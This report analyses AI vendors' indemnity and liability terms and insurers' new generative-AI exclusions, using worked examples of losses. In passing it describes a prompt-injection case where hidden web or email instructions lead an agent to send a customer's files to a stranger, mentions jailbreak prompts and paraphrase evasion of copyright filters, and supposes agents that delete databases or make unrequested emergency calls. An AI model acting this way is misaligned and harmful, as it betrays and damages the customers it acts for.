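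These protections can change while a customer is using the product. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement bars the company from materially reducing a customer's output indemnity without written consent. Anthropic can change its terms on 30 days' notice, but not retroactively.

### Microsoft's required safeguards

Microsoft explains in the most detail what customers must do to keep their protection. The requirements depend on how much of the product the customer can change. A business that uses a ready-made Copilot with fixed safety systems mainly has to leave those systems alone. A business that builds its own application on Azure OpenAI Service, where it can write instructions and adjust the filters, also has to follow Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations*.

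If the retailer built its leaflet writer this way, it would need to:

- give the model a standing instruction, which Microsoft calls a metaprompt, to avoid copyright infringement;
- test the application for output that reproduces other people's work, deal with any significant and continuing copying, and keep a report;
- run a filter that blocks text matching protected material;
- run another filter that blocks jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to make the model ignore its rules.

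The rules are looser for code. The customer can set the filter to label a match instead of blocking it, but must then comply with any licence the label cites. This makes sense because programmers often publish code that anyone may reuse on stated terms, such as crediting the author, while novelists rarely license their prose that way.

Some applications show text to the user before the filter has finished checking it. Since May 2024, Microsoft has refused to cover text that the filter flags afterwards. The retailer might therefore run the filter and still lose protection for a page, because the warning arrived after an employee had copied it into the leaflet. For code, the customer keeps its protection if it complies with the cited licence.

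Microsoft does not check compliance in advance. The customer must prove that it complied, and hand over the test report, when it asks Microsoft to defend a claim. A retailer that skipped the tests could pay for the service for years and learn that it had no indemnity only after receiving the publisher's letter. Existing customers normally get six months to adopt a new safeguard, but requirements for a new model or feature can apply from its launch.

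Since August 2026, Microsoft's terms have required customers with configurable products to follow the published safeguards even if they keep the default settings, according to SAMexpert's *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026), a guide to Microsoft's licences. Microsoft described the change as a clarification. Its *Summary of Changes* (2026) lists another clarification in November, to the rules on responsible use of its AI services.

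None of this shows how much copying the filters prevent, and Microsoft publishes no error rate alongside the requirements. It asks customers to deal only with "significant ongoing reproduction", so it seems to accept that some copying will get through. A text filter can compare output with a stored passage word by word, but it may miss a close paraphrase, which a court can still find infringing.

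Ippolito and colleagues demonstrated this gap in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022). They built a filter that stopped a model from reproducing any exact passage of its training data. The model still reproduced memorised material in slightly altered form, especially when the researchers changed the style of the prompt. The experiment does not measure the current Azure system, because it used older models and Microsoft's jailbreak filter might stop some such prompts. But it suggests that a vendor relying on exact matches would be indemnifying customers for a good deal of copying that its filter cannot catch.

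Microsoft requires surprisingly little of customers that generate images. They have to include the standing instruction and run the tests, but they don't have to add a content filter. This suggests that Microsoft's promise covers more than the risks customers can control with filters. Microsoft may have its own safeguards that customers cannot switch off, or it may expect few claims.

### Whether vendors cover what they can control

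The carve-outs fit fairly well with Priest's theory that a warranty leaves each loss with whoever can prevent it more cheaply. The vendor chooses the training data and builds the filters, while the customer chooses the prompt, uploads the catalogue and decides whether to print a logo on a box. Microsoft asks less of customers who use a fixed Copilot than of those who configure their own application, as one would expect if its main concern were customers' conduct. Google and Amazon decline to cover models that other companies trained, even when they host those models.

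But the vendors might have made many of these promises even if they had little control over copying, because rightsholders sue them anyway. Directions on Microsoft noted that by the time Microsoft announced its commitment, it faced a class action over GitHub Copilot, and authors and entertainers had sued OpenAI and Meta over training data. A group of authors who want a large payment, or a ruling that stops a company from using their books, will sue the company that trained the model. If they also sue a customer, the same lawyers can defend both companies with most of the same arguments, at little extra cost.

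The vendor also gains control of the customer's case. A small retailer might settle quickly or hire a lawyer who has never argued about fair use, and a bad ruling against the retailer could hurt the vendor in later cases. Paying one customer's legal bills could be worthwhile for a vendor whose business depends on how courts treat AI and copyright, even if the customer had not asked.

This explanation works best for training data. Google's training promise costs it little if Google would have to defend its training in court anyway, which could be why the clause has no carve-outs of its own. But Google also chose the data, so the promise fits the idea that vendors cover what they control equally well. An outsider can't tell from the promise which motive mattered more.

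Promises to cover output are a better test. The publisher of the home-repair manual has a straightforward complaint against the retailer that printed 40,000 copies of its pages. Its case against the vendor is harder to make, and it may not sue the vendor at all. A vendor that defends the retailer therefore takes on the expense of a lawsuit it could otherwise have avoided. Most vendors also insist on filters for output coverage, and all of them impose conditions on what the customer does. The likelihood of being sued may explain why vendors make training promises so readily, but control over the output better explains the conditions they attach to covering it.

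Neither explanation accounts for the exclusion of free products. AWS covers its coding tool Kiro but not the free tier, Google Cloud covers output only from services the customer pays for, and Anthropic covers only paid use. If a free tier runs the same model with the same filters, it is just as likely to copy someone's work, but its users bring in no revenue to offset the cost of a claim. The lack of an indemnity is therefore not evidence of a worse model.

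OpenAI provided a more informative exclusion in October 2026, when it introduced Prompt-to-Voice, which creates a synthetic voice from a written description. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to contracts, dates the feature's terms to 17 October in its entry *API Indemnity Exclusion Trademark Claims*. OpenAI requires customers to get consent before they reproduce anyone's voice, and gives no indemnity for the feature or its output. OpenAI evidently expected an indemnity for voices to cost more than one for text, though the two should be about equally cheap if rightsholders would sue OpenAI anyway. One possible reason is that customers can describe a singer without naming them, which a filter might miss. Another is legal uncertainty, because claims over a person's voice often rest on laws other than copyright.

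As the pump and indemnity examples showed, a firm that makes an unlimited promise at a modest price must expect few claims or small ones. In copyright cases, the law itself keeps many claims small, so the lack of a cap is weaker evidence of confidence than it appears. A US rightsholder can choose either its actual losses together with the infringer's profits, or statutory damages, which are usually limited to $30,000 per work. The limit rises to $150,000 for wilful infringement, but vendors should rarely have to pay that much because they exclude customers that knew they were infringing.

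Suppose the model gave the same two pages to 3,000 retailers, and each one printed them and lost in court. At $30,000 each, the vendor would owe $90 million, plus legal fees. That would be a large loss for one product, but the companies making these promises could pay it. It is far less than the $30 billion that a single fault could cost the vendor in the earlier example.

Vendors can also stop a copyright loss from growing. Once the publisher complains, the vendor can add the manual to its filter. OpenAI may replace a service that seems likely to attract an infringement claim, or end the contract and refund prepaid fees if it can neither replace the service nor license the material. Google and Amazon also limit their losses by excluding use after a complaint from their indemnities. An unlimited indemnity is therefore less open-ended than it sounds, and some of the vendors' willingness to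 offer one comes from the nature of copyright claims rather than confidence in their filters.

Records of paid claims would help show how much these promises cost vendors. A vendor that had defended hundreds of customers over output would clearly be carrying a real risk, but for one that had defended none, the promise might be little more than advertising. The indemnity clauses do not require vendors to publish these figures, and vendors that settle have good reason to keep the amounts confidential, so the absence of a publicly known payment would not show that no vendor had ever paid.

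Vendors have also extended this promise to software that acts on its own. ConductAtlas (2026) compared Amazon's contract before and after 20 August 2026 and found that Amazon had added AWS DevOps Agent and AWS Security Agent to the services it indemnifies. Amazon will defend the customer, on the usual conditions, if DevOps Agent writes a script that copies another company's code, but this indemnity does not apply if an original script deletes the customer's database.

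## Wrong answers and harmful actions: the risks vendors leave with customers

Outside intellectual property, Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google promise little about what their models write or do. Amazon's indemnity, for example, does not help a customer whose agent deletes a database. The four companies' published business terms also restrict what a customer can recover when a model fails.

### How the terms limit a customer's claim

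To get compensation under a contract, a customer has to show that the vendor broke a promise. Anthropic supplies its services and their output "as is" and disclaims any warranty that they are accurate, complete or free of errors. OpenAI does not guarantee that a customer's content, which includes the model's output, will be accurate. In the general terms for its cloud services, Google (2025) disclaims every warranty it has not expressly given, along with any representation about information that customers access through those services.

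OpenAI warrants that its services will work, in all material respects, as its documentation describes. This warranty would help a customer if a documented feature did not work. It would help much less with a false answer, unless the documentation, which OpenAI writes, promised a correct one.

A customer that can show a vendor broke a promise must also show a loss that the contract covers. All three vendors exclude lost profits and indirect losses, meaning the knock-on costs of a failure. They cap their liability for any other losses at an amount based on recent fees.

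| Vendor | Cap on most claims | Main claims outside the cap | Claims the customer must cover for the vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Amount paid in the 12 months before the event | Indemnities, gross negligence, wilful misconduct | Those related to the customer's application or content, or to use that breaks the agreement |
| Anthropic | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Indemnities | Those related to inputs and other customer data, or to use that breaks Anthropic's policies |
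| Google Cloud | Fees paid for the relevant group of services in the 12 months before the event | Indemnities, fraud, infringement of the customer's intellectual property | Those arising from the customer's application, project, data or branding, or from forbidden uses |

The OpenAI entries come from the company's May 2025 agreement. According to a summary by ConductAtlas, the version dated 1 January 2026 keeps the twelve-month cap and the bar on indirect losses. Cohere, a smaller developer, also limits each side's liability to twelve months' fees, according to ConductAtlas.

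Vendors give customers less protection for free services and unfinished products. Google limits its liability for free services to $5,000. For products it has not generally released, Google Cloud caps its liability at the ordinary limit or $25,000, whichever is lower, and gives no indemnity. OpenAI accepts no liability for its beta services.

### A $5 million mistake

Suppose a company that blends animal feed pays $200,000 a year for a model. An employee asks how much copper sheep can tolerate, and the model gives a figure that is far too high. The company uses that figure to mix 900 tonnes of feed, which poisons several flocks. It spends $1.4 million recalling and destroying the feed and $2.1 million compensating farmers, and loses $1.5 million in profit when other customers cancel their orders.

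If the vendor never promised accurate answers, the company may have no contract claim and would bear the whole $5 million. If the vendor did break a promise, the exclusion of indirect losses still removes the $1.5 million in lost profit from the claim, and the vendor's lawyers would probably argue that it removes the farmers' compensation too. Even if that argument fails, the cap limits recovery on the remaining $3.5 million to $200,000. The company would then bear $4.8 million, or 96 percent of its loss. For the cap to equal the loss, the company would have needed to spend $5 million a year on the model.

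The recovery could easily be smaller. A company that signed up three months before the accident and has paid only $50,000 can recover at most $50,000. Google counts fees separately for each group of services, so a customer that spends $150,000 on office software and $50,000 on the cloud platform that runs its model has a $50,000 cap for the model's failures.

OpenAI's exception for gross negligence could change the result, because it lifts both the cap and the bar on indirect losses. But gross negligence is an extreme failure to take care, and occasional wrong figures from a model sold with a warning about such errors would be weak evidence of it. Anthropic's clause has no such exception, and it applies the cap to negligence claims as well as contract claims, as far as the law allows.

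A fee-based cap also makes the vendor's exposure predictable. If each customer had a 1 percent annual chance of a $5 million loss, full liability would cost the vendor an average of $50,000 per customer, a quarter of the feed company's fees. With the cap, the average would be $2,000, or 1 percent of those fees. The vendor does not need to know whether a customer drafts memos or mixes sheep feed, because the most it can owe depends on the customer's fees, not on the harm an error causes.

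### When the customer has to pay the vendor

The caps apply to both sides, but they exempt indemnities, including those the customer gives. In the drain-cleaner case, the family might sue the vendor directly and win $900,000. If the vendor were OpenAI, it could then demand that money from the retailer, because OpenAI's customers agree to cover third-party claims related to the applications they build, and the retailer built the chatbot. No cap would limit that demand, but if the retailer sued OpenAI, it could recover at most its $60,000 in annual fees.

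The retailer would have arguments against paying. A court might read the clause narrowly if the vendor's own carelessness caused the injury. Google's version covers a claim only to the extent that it arises from the customer's application or other listed causes, so a court could divide the blame. Anthropic's indemnity does not mention applications or output, but it does cover claims related to inputs, and the question about the drain was an input.

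OpenAI has broadened the indemnity it requires from customers. OpenAI's *Business Terms*, an earlier version of the agreement, made customers responsible for claims over their input. The May 2025 agreement refers instead to customer content, which the earlier version defined as input and output together. If that definition still applies, a business that publishes a defamatory paragraph written by the model could have to defend OpenAI against the person defamed.

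These clauses matter most when the customer can pay. A small retailer with no insurance for the accident might go bankrupt, and the vendor would then bear the loss regardless of the contract.

### False statements

None of the three vendors accepts general liability for false output. Anthropic's customers are responsible for deciding whether output suits their purpose and whether a person should review it. They must also warn their own users to check factual claims independently, because these may be "false, incomplete, misleading" or out of date. A retailer that left this warning off its chatbot would breach the contract even if the chatbot never gave bad advice.

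OpenAI adds stricter warnings to products it sells for specialised work. Under its service terms, clinicians who use ChatGPT for Healthcare must always verify its information and must not rely primarily on its output when making decisions about a patient. They may not use it to analyse medical images, heart traces or genetic sequences. ChatGPT for Financial Services is for information only, and customers remain responsible for their decisions. ConductAtlas dates the financial terms to September 2026, so they were not written for much weaker models.

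OpenAI knows more about its buyers when it sells to one profession, but it doesn't control what they ask or what they do with the answers. These products therefore only partly test whether a vendor would accept liability if it controlled the customer's conduct. IPsoft, which sells AI software to businesses, also states in its terms that it does not test or verify outputs, and tells customers to check them.

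### Discriminatory decisions

An employer whose hiring tool rejects older applicants gets no help from the vendors' indemnities, which cover only intellectual property, and may even owe the vendor money. OpenAI's customers promise not to use the service illegally or in ways that violate other people's rights, and must indemnify it for claims related to a breach of that promise. Under Anthropic's terms, Anthropic must comply with the laws on providing the service, and the customer with the laws on using it. Neither has to indemnify the other to the extent that a claim arises from the other's own violation of law, so the employer would have a defence if Anthropic had broken the law.

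Here it is less clear that the customer can prevent the harm more cheaply than the vendor. An employer that has screened 2,000 people can compare how often the tool rejected older and younger applicants, which the vendor often can't do because it doesn't know who was hired. An employer that has screened only 30 has too few cases to distinguish bias from chance. The vendor could test the model once on thousands of pairs of CVs that differ only in the year of graduation, and every customer would benefit. If the contract leaves the whole loss with employers, the vendor has little financial reason to run that test, apart from the risk that applicants sue it directly.

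### Security failures

OpenAI accepts somewhat more responsibility for security. It promises to follow a stated set of security measures, and customers can ask once a year for an independent auditor's report on them. If OpenAI breaks its security promise or its duty of confidentiality, the customer can claim lost profits and other indirect losses.

The cap still applies. If thieves stole the feed company's recipes because OpenAI had neglected its security measures, the feed company might lose $5 million in future sales. It could include those sales in its claim but would still collect only $200,000. Anthropic treats prompts and outputs as the customer's confidential information and must protect them with reasonable care, but if it fails, the cap and the bar on indirect losses both still apply. Google's general terms do not exempt security breaches from either limit.

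The cap is therefore weaker evidence that a vendor doubts its model. A vendor controls its own servers far better than its model's answers, yet it caps losses from a break-in at the same twelve months' fees. The kinds of loss OpenAI accepts liability for are a better guide to what it believes it can control. It accepts liability for indirect losses when its own security fails, but not when its model gives a false answer.

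An attacker can also hide instructions in a web page or email that an AI agent reads, which doesn't require breaking into the vendor's systems. If the agent follows them and sends the customer's files to a stranger, OpenAI could argue that its security measures worked as promised and that the loss falls under its terms for agents.

### Actions by AI agents

OpenAI's terms of November 2026 make customers responsible for what its agents do and share on their behalf. The customer decides what access and authority to give an agent, and must set limits and review its actions in proportion to the risk. If an agent buys the wrong thing, the customer must raise the error with the bank or payment company. In these terms, OpenAI does not accept responsibility for an agent that ignores a clear instruction.

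Google Cloud defines AI agents as goal-oriented systems that carry out tasks for a customer, with or without supervision. According to ConductAtlas, Google extended its list of forbidden uses, which includes emergency calls, to cover agents in October 2026, and extended the customer's duty to indemnify Google to match. Suppose an agent that handles deliveries phones an ambulance without being told to and sends it to the wrong address. The customer might have to defend Google against a resulting lawsuit, although a court would first have to decide whether an action nobody requested counts as the customer's use of the agent.

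Customers can prevent some of these losses cheaply. A business can give an agent a payment card with a $500 limit, or let it read a database but not delete anything. Reviewing each action costs much more. If an agent takes 3,000 actions a day and a person needs one minute to check each, the checking takes 50 hours, which is more than six full-time employees can do in a day. Few businesses would buy an agent that needed so much checking, so many will review only a sample and bear the remaining risk themselves.

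### What ordinary software contracts already contain

Most of these clauses are older than generative AI, and nearly all the software licences in Marotta-Wurgler's 2007 study favoured the seller. Google uses the same general terms for AI models, office software, data analysis and security tools, so a customer that loses a spreadsheet faces the same form of liability cap as one that acts on a false answer.

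Recent counts also suggest that AI vendors are not unusual in limiting their liability. ConductAtlas tracks the terms of 352 platforms, including many that do not primarily sell AI. Its *Limitation of Liability Cap* lists caps on 285 of them (81 percent), and its *Exclusion of indirect and consequential damages* lists that exclusion on 292 (83 percent). According to figures from the contract-rating company TermScout and Stanford's CodeX centre, published in March 2025, 88 percent of AI vendors cap their own liability. The small difference between the two rates for caps may come from how each group chose and classified its contracts.

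TermScout and CodeX also found that 33 percent of AI vendors offered an indemnity for intellectual property claims, and that only 17 percent warranted that a product would match its documentation. OpenAI's contract contains both, which makes it fairly generous by comparison. A business therefore cannot assume that a smaller vendor will make the same copyright promises as the largest ones.

The clauses that reveal something about AI are the ones vendors had to write specifically for it. A company that sells accounting software wouldn't normally require its customers to warn everyone that the totals may be false. Anthropic's requirement that customers warn users, OpenAI's rules for clinicians and the new terms for agents all address the possibility that a system working as designed will still produce a false statement or an unwanted action. These clauses show that vendors expect such failures,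 but not how often, because a lawyer would add the same warning whether the error rate was one in a hundred or one in a million.

### Why vendors refuse

Bargaining power probably affects some contracts. Google's published terms do not apply to customers that signed an offline version, and those customers may have negotiated more protection. The published terms also make concessions to public bodies in the United States, such as leaving out the choice of law for state and local governments, but these bodies get the same twelve-month cap as everyone else. If vendors imposed the cap only because they could, a smaller company such as Cohere should have to offer something better to win business, but it uses nearly the same formula. Buyers may not compare vendors on this term, though, in which case competition would do little to improve it.

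The customer's ability to prevent losses explains the terms on false statements better. The feed company knew that sheep would eat its product and could have checked one number against a veterinary table in a few minutes. The explanation is weaker when errors are hard to notice, when a customer has too little data to detect bias, or when checking costs as much as the model saves. It is weakest for agents, which customers buy largely to avoid supervising the work.

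Vendors' lack of control fits the AI-specific warnings and would explain why OpenAI disclaims accuracy even in products for hospitals and banks. But if the refusals closely tracked model reliability, vendors should have relaxed them as models improved. OpenAI has used the same formula to cap its liability in its earlier business terms and its May 2025 and January 2026 agreements. ConductAtlas (2026) still recorded a liability cap in Google Cloud's terms in May, and the changes Google lists for its cloud platform between February and June 2026 concern matters such as billing and product names. Vendors added the new disclaimers when they entered finance and began to sell agents, so the disclaimers seem to depend more on the size of the possible loss than on the error rate.

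Claims over false answers would also be hard to prove, which would discourage even a vendor that trusted its model from covering them. A copyright indemnity starts with a rightsholder's complaint, which both sides can recognise. Before paying for a false answer, a vendor would want to establish what the employee typed, whether the answer was wrong or merely incomplete, and whether a careful reader would have acted on it. It would also have to guard against customers that blame the model for their own bad decisions. These disputes would be expensive even if the model rarely made mistakes.

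This explains the refusal to cover small losses better than a fear of large losses does. A vendor could cap both individual claims and the total, and promise to refund, say, $500 for each proven error. None of the three vendors promises this in its standard terms, which suggests that they expect too many errors, too many disputes about errors, or both.

### What a guarantee of results would need

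A vendor could make a stronger promise if it chose the task, controlled the settings and could verify the result. The customer would then lose much of its freedom to adapt the product, as with the security warranty that required fixed settings. Insurers also back some guarantees of AI performance.

Suppose a vendor charges the feed company $200,000 a year to copy the details of 400,000 invoices into its accounts, or 50 cents per invoice. The vendor runs the tool itself and accepts only invoices in formats it has tested. If the tool gets one invoice in a thousand wrong, and each error costs an average of $60 to correct, the vendor can expect to pay $24,000 a year, or 12 percent of its revenue. Either side can prove an error by comparing the invoice with the record. Before it signs, the vendor can estimate the error rate by checking a sample of past invoices, and it can limit its payment for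 any single error.

The vendor couldn't do the same for the question about copper. One false answer led to a $5 million loss, but the same answer might have cost a student writing an essay nothing. The vendor would need to know how the customer planned to use the figure, and would then in effect be selling advice on animal feed.

For agents, control over what the system can reach may matter more than a low error rate. A vendor might run an agent that handles refunds for an online shop, with a limit of $200 per order and $5,000 per day. The vendor could agree to repay wrongful refunds even if the agent sometimes makes mistakes, because a fault that affected every order would cost at most $5,000 a day until someone noticed. Losses from an agent with access to the shop's main bank account would have no comparable limit.

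## How insurers are excluding AI from ordinary business policies

A business left to bear an AI loss will probably turn to its own insurer, whose policy may by now exclude generative AI.

### How an exclusion reaches a policy

Few US insurers write their basic policies from scratch. Most build on forms from ISO, the Insurance Services Office, a unit of the data company Verisk. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* cites a law firm's estimate that ISO forms underlie about 82 percent of US property and casualty policies. A new form is not in itself a sign of alarm, since ISO revised or introduced more than 780 of them in 2025, according to Verisk's *Core Lines 2025 Year In Review Report*. In this case insurers had asked for help with generative AI, as Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* explains. (The Big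 "I" is a trade association of independent insurance agents.)

Before using a form, an insurer normally files it with the regulator in each state where it sells the policy. Some states have "file-and-use" laws, which let the insurer use the form unless the regulator objects within a set time. Surplus lines insurers, which cover risks that ordinary insurers turn down, face looser rules on forms, and some of them were already excluding AI before the ISO wording took effect.

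The AI exclusion forms are optional. The underwriter, who decides whether to insure a customer and on what terms, can add one to a customer's policy at the yearly renewal and leave it off another's. Haynes Boone, a law firm that advises policyholders, tells them to negotiate.

Joe Lam, who helped write Verisk's AI exclusion forms, argued in Insurance Journal that without an exclusion, underwriters might refuse to insure a customer at all. A hardware retailer is better off with a general liability policy that excludes AI than with no policy.

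### The three ISO forms

In January 2026, ISO introduced forms that exclude harm arising out of generative AI. The broadest, CG 40 47, excludes all three kinds of harm that a commercial general liability (CGL) policy covers: bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage from separate cover for products and completed work, which pays for harm that happens after a product is sold or a job is finished.

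The Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), the text of CG 40 48, is one page long and consists of an exclusion and a definition. It defines generative AI as a machine-based learning system or model, trained on data, that has "the ability to create content or responses", and lists text, images, audio, video and code only as examples. The Insurance Services Office used the same definition in CG 35 08. The definition doesn't depend on who built or runs the system, so a retailer that rents a model is in the same position as one that trained its own.

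The words "arising out of" determine how closely AI must be connected to a loss for the exclusion to apply. US courts have often read them to require only a loose causal link, although they also tend to read exclusions narrowly. Gallagher's *What construction companies should know*, a broker's guide, gives the example of an error in an AI-assisted drawing that contributes to a structural failure. Even if engineers checked and approved the drawing, the insurer may argue that the loss arose out of generative AI.

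In *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, Rosanes quotes Matt Levin of the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage, who warned that a contractor could lose cover after using AI for a single estimate or design decision, if that work contributed to the claim. Under that condition, a builder who used a chatbot to write the covering letter for a bid should not lose cover when the roof leaks, because the letter had nothing to do with the roof.

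### Berkley's "absolute" exclusion

The insurer W.R. Berkley wrote a much broader exclusion for different policies. According to the National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*, Berkley intended it for directors' and officers' (D&O), errors and omissions (E&O), and fiduciary liability insurance, the last of which protects the people who run employee benefit plans.

DAC Beachcroft's *AI and Policy Wordings* (2026) reproduces an exclusion that removes cover for claims based on "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI "by any person or entity". It applies even if the policyholder has not used AI. If a supplier's AI forecasting software overestimates demand and shareholders sue the policyholder's directors over the unsold stock, the insurer could refuse to defend them. The exclusion also lists specific failures, such as not noticing that someone else's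 content was generated by AI.

Berkley's definition of AI goes well beyond generative systems. Jones Day (2026) quotes it as covering any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs, including predictions, recommendations and decisions. A credit-scoring model would qualify, and a spam filter probably would too.

The word "alleged" has drawn the most criticism. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a think-tank paper, points out that an insurer can invoke the exclusion if a claimant merely asserts, even on a weak basis, that AI was involved. But claimants usually want the insurer's money, so a well-advised one might leave AI out of the complaint. The insurer would then have to show that someone had used AI.

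Absolute exclusions have also appeared in employment practices policies, which cover discrimination claims. Cyber insurance has changed least. Fenwick reports that many cyber insurers still treat AI as a new route to familiar losses such as data theft and fraud, and that some have added wording confirming that they cover deepfake scams.

### A copied slogan and a batch of faulty parts

The hardware retailer asks its model for a slogan for a sealant, and the model produces "Dry by dinner", which a rival has used for years. The rival sues. The retailer spends $70,000 on lawyers and settles for $90,000.

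The standard CGL policy covers the use of another firm's slogan in an advertisement as personal and advertising injury, so the insurer would normally pay for the defence and the settlement, less any deductible. With CG 40 47 or CG 40 48 attached, the insurer would pay for neither. The model's vendor may not pay either, because the large vendors' copyright indemnities exclude trademark claims and many slogans are trademarks. The retailer would then have to pay the whole $160,000.

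The second claim is harder. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons 2026) describes a badly calibrated AI vision system that passes an entire run of defective products before anyone notices. Suppose the products are brake parts, and some fail on the road and injure people. The injuries would normally fall under the manufacturer's CGL policy or its separate products cover. CG 40 48 would not exclude them, and CG 40 47 and CG 35 08 would do so only if the vision system is generative AI.

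The manufacturer seems to have the better argument that a conventional inspection model, which takes a photograph and returns "pass" or "fail", is not generative AI. The insurer could call that result a response, which is all the definition literally requires, but then nearly every trained model would be generative and the word would hardly narrow the exclusion. The Big "I" draws the usual distinction, in which ordinary AI processes data and makes decisions while generative AI creates new content. The manufacturer could add that courts read ambiguous wording against the insurer, and that Berkley had shown how easily an insurer can write a definition that includes decisions.

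The manufacturer's position would be weaker if it had replaced the old camera system with a general-purpose model that can also describe images in words. The ISO definition depends on what a system can create, so it would probably include such a model even if the factory only ever asked for "pass" or "fail". The manufacturer could therefore lose its cover by upgrading its inspection system.

| Wording | Policies it attaches to | The copied slogan | Injuries from parts that a pass/fail system missed |
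|---|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | CGL | Excluded | Excluded only if the system counts as generative AI |
| CG 40 48 | CGL | Excluded | Not affected |
| CG 35 08 | Separate products and completed work cover | Not affected | Excluded only if the system counts as generative AI |
| Berkley's exclusion | D&O, E&O and fiduciary liability | Would exclude a suit against the retailer's directors over it | Would exclude a suit against the manufacturer's directors over it |

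### What insurers have filed

By April 2026, Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had filed to adopt the ISO forms or their own equivalents, according to Rosanes (2026) in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers filed AI exclusions in 2026.

Trades Coverage reported the largest count, with 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions up to 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. Every state except Minnesota had at least one. These figures count filings, not policies, and this has caused some confusion, including in the title of Rosanes's article. One insurer that files the same form in 40 states creates at least 40 records. A form "in force" is one the insurer may use, and it could be attached to 50,000 policies or to none.

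Regulators have rarely refused these filings, but reports differ on how often they approve them. The news site The Information reported in April that states had approved over 80 percent of large insurers' requests. In Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, Insuraviews, a company that analyses filings, put approvals at just over 41 percent and refusals at under 1 percent. The two may have counted different filings, and many of those in the Insuraviews data were probably still pending. When regulators did refuse, their reasons included overly broad wording and missing definitions of generative AI.

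### What insurers have used

Insurers can file an exclusion form without using it, as the Big "I" notes. AIG told the Illinois regulator that generative AI was a "wide-ranging technology" and that events leading to claims would probably become more common. But it told the *Financial Times* in November 2025 that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions at the time, according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Uneasy About Covering Corporate AI Risks*. CSIS still reported this as AIG's position in 2026.

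The other companies' plans are less clear. *Insurance Journal* could not reach Berkley for comment. Tom's Hardware reported that Chubb covers some AI incidents but excludes "widespread" ones, which suggests a narrower exclusion than its filing would allow. Rosanes lists Travelers and Berkshire Hathaway among the companies that filed but includes no statement from either about when it would attach the forms.

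Some insurers are using AI exclusions. Gallagher said that these exclusions had started to appear in commercial general liability (CGL) policies, according to *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks*. Haynes Boone quotes one from an actual policy that removes coverage for any claim "in any way involving" the policyholder's use of generative AI. But Lam did not know how many insurers had adopted the ISO forms, and in September 2026 *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that most insurers were still silent on AI.

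George Lewin-Smith, co-founder of Testudo, which sells AI liability cover, had forecast much wider use. He expected 95 percent of insurers to use the exclusions immediately, which would have brought Testudo more customers.

Even less is known about refused claims. Alana McMullin, a lawyer at Lathrop GPM who handles insurance disputes, told *Insurance Journal* that no leading case had yet shown how courts would interpret the exclusions. In October 2026, John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, spoke of "very limited claim activity to date" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Few refusals would be expected this early, because the ISO forms only took effect in January and an injured person may take a year or two to sue.

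CSIS offers an industry chart that compares 14 AI risks with eight kinds of insurance and marks about 80 percent of the combinations as excluded. The chart is weaker evidence of a retreat by insurers than it looks, because many of those combinations were probably never insured. Nobody would expect a directors and officers (D&O) policy, for example, to cover every AI risk. The chart also dates from October 2025, before the ISO forms took effect, so it can't show what they changed.

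### Missing information

Insurers set premiums from records of past losses, and they have few for AI. In 2025 the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents underwriters at the Lloyd's insurance market in London, surveyed 144 market participants. It found that their answers rested mostly on opinion, because insurers collect little data on how customers use AI. CSIS quotes this survey and also the reinsurance broker Lockton Re, which said that commercial general liability (CGL) insurers do not currently model or price AI risks at all.

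CSIS also argues that AI losses vary too much in size to have a meaningful average, but it overstates the problem by grouping different kinds of loss together. It says that the same kind of failure, a system confidently producing false content, cost Air Canada C$812, the engineering firm Arup $25 million and Anthropic $1.5 billion. But Arup lost its money to criminals who used a deepfake, and Anthropic paid for downloading pirated books. A CGL insurer could price chatbot errors without knowing much about deepfake fraud or book piracy.

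Insurers also worry about lawsuits. A Gallagher study found that AI-related suits rose by 978 percent between 2021 and 2025. The increase is so large partly because there were few suits in 2021. McMullin says most of the suits have concerned intellectual property, privacy, discrimination, consumer protection and statements to investors. Few of these involve the bodily injury or property damage that CG 40 47 excludes, so the suits explain Berkley's exclusion better than ISO's.

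Insurers may refuse to cover AI they don't understand. Mosaic, a specialist insurer, sells cover for software enhanced with AI but has declined to cover large language models such as ChatGPT, whose outputs it called "a black box".

### When one fault hits every policy

Insurers also worry that many customers depend on the same few models. If an insurer has 1,000 policies, each with a 1 percent chance per year of a $1 million loss, it can expect ten claims a year, costing $10 million. It therefore needs to charge each customer at least $10,000 a year.

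If the losses are independent, the standard deviation, which measures how far a typical year strays from the average, is:

$1 million × √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ $3.1 million

Most years will cost between $7 million and $13 million. A year with more than 20 claims should occur less than once every 500 years.

If instead all 1,000 customers use the same model and the only danger is a fault that hits them all at once, each customer still has a 1 percent chance of losing $1 million, and the insurer's average cost is still $10 million a year. But the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the remaining year, so the standard deviation rises to almost $100 million.

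The difference affects the premium because it changes how much money the insurer has to keep in reserve. To be able to pay every claim in 199 years out of 200, the insurer needs about $19 million in the independent case. Premiums supply $10 million, and investors have to put up the other $9 million. In the shared case, investors have to put up $990 million. If they want a return of 8 percent a year, their money adds $720 to each premium in the independent case and $79,200 in the shared case. Few businesses would pay $89,200 a year to insure against an average loss of $10,000.

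Selling more policies does not reduce an insurer's relative risk from a fault that the policies share. With 4,000 independent policies, the standard deviation falls from about 31 percent of the expected loss to 16 percent, but with a shared fault, the standard deviation stays at nearly ten times the expected loss however many policies the insurer sells.

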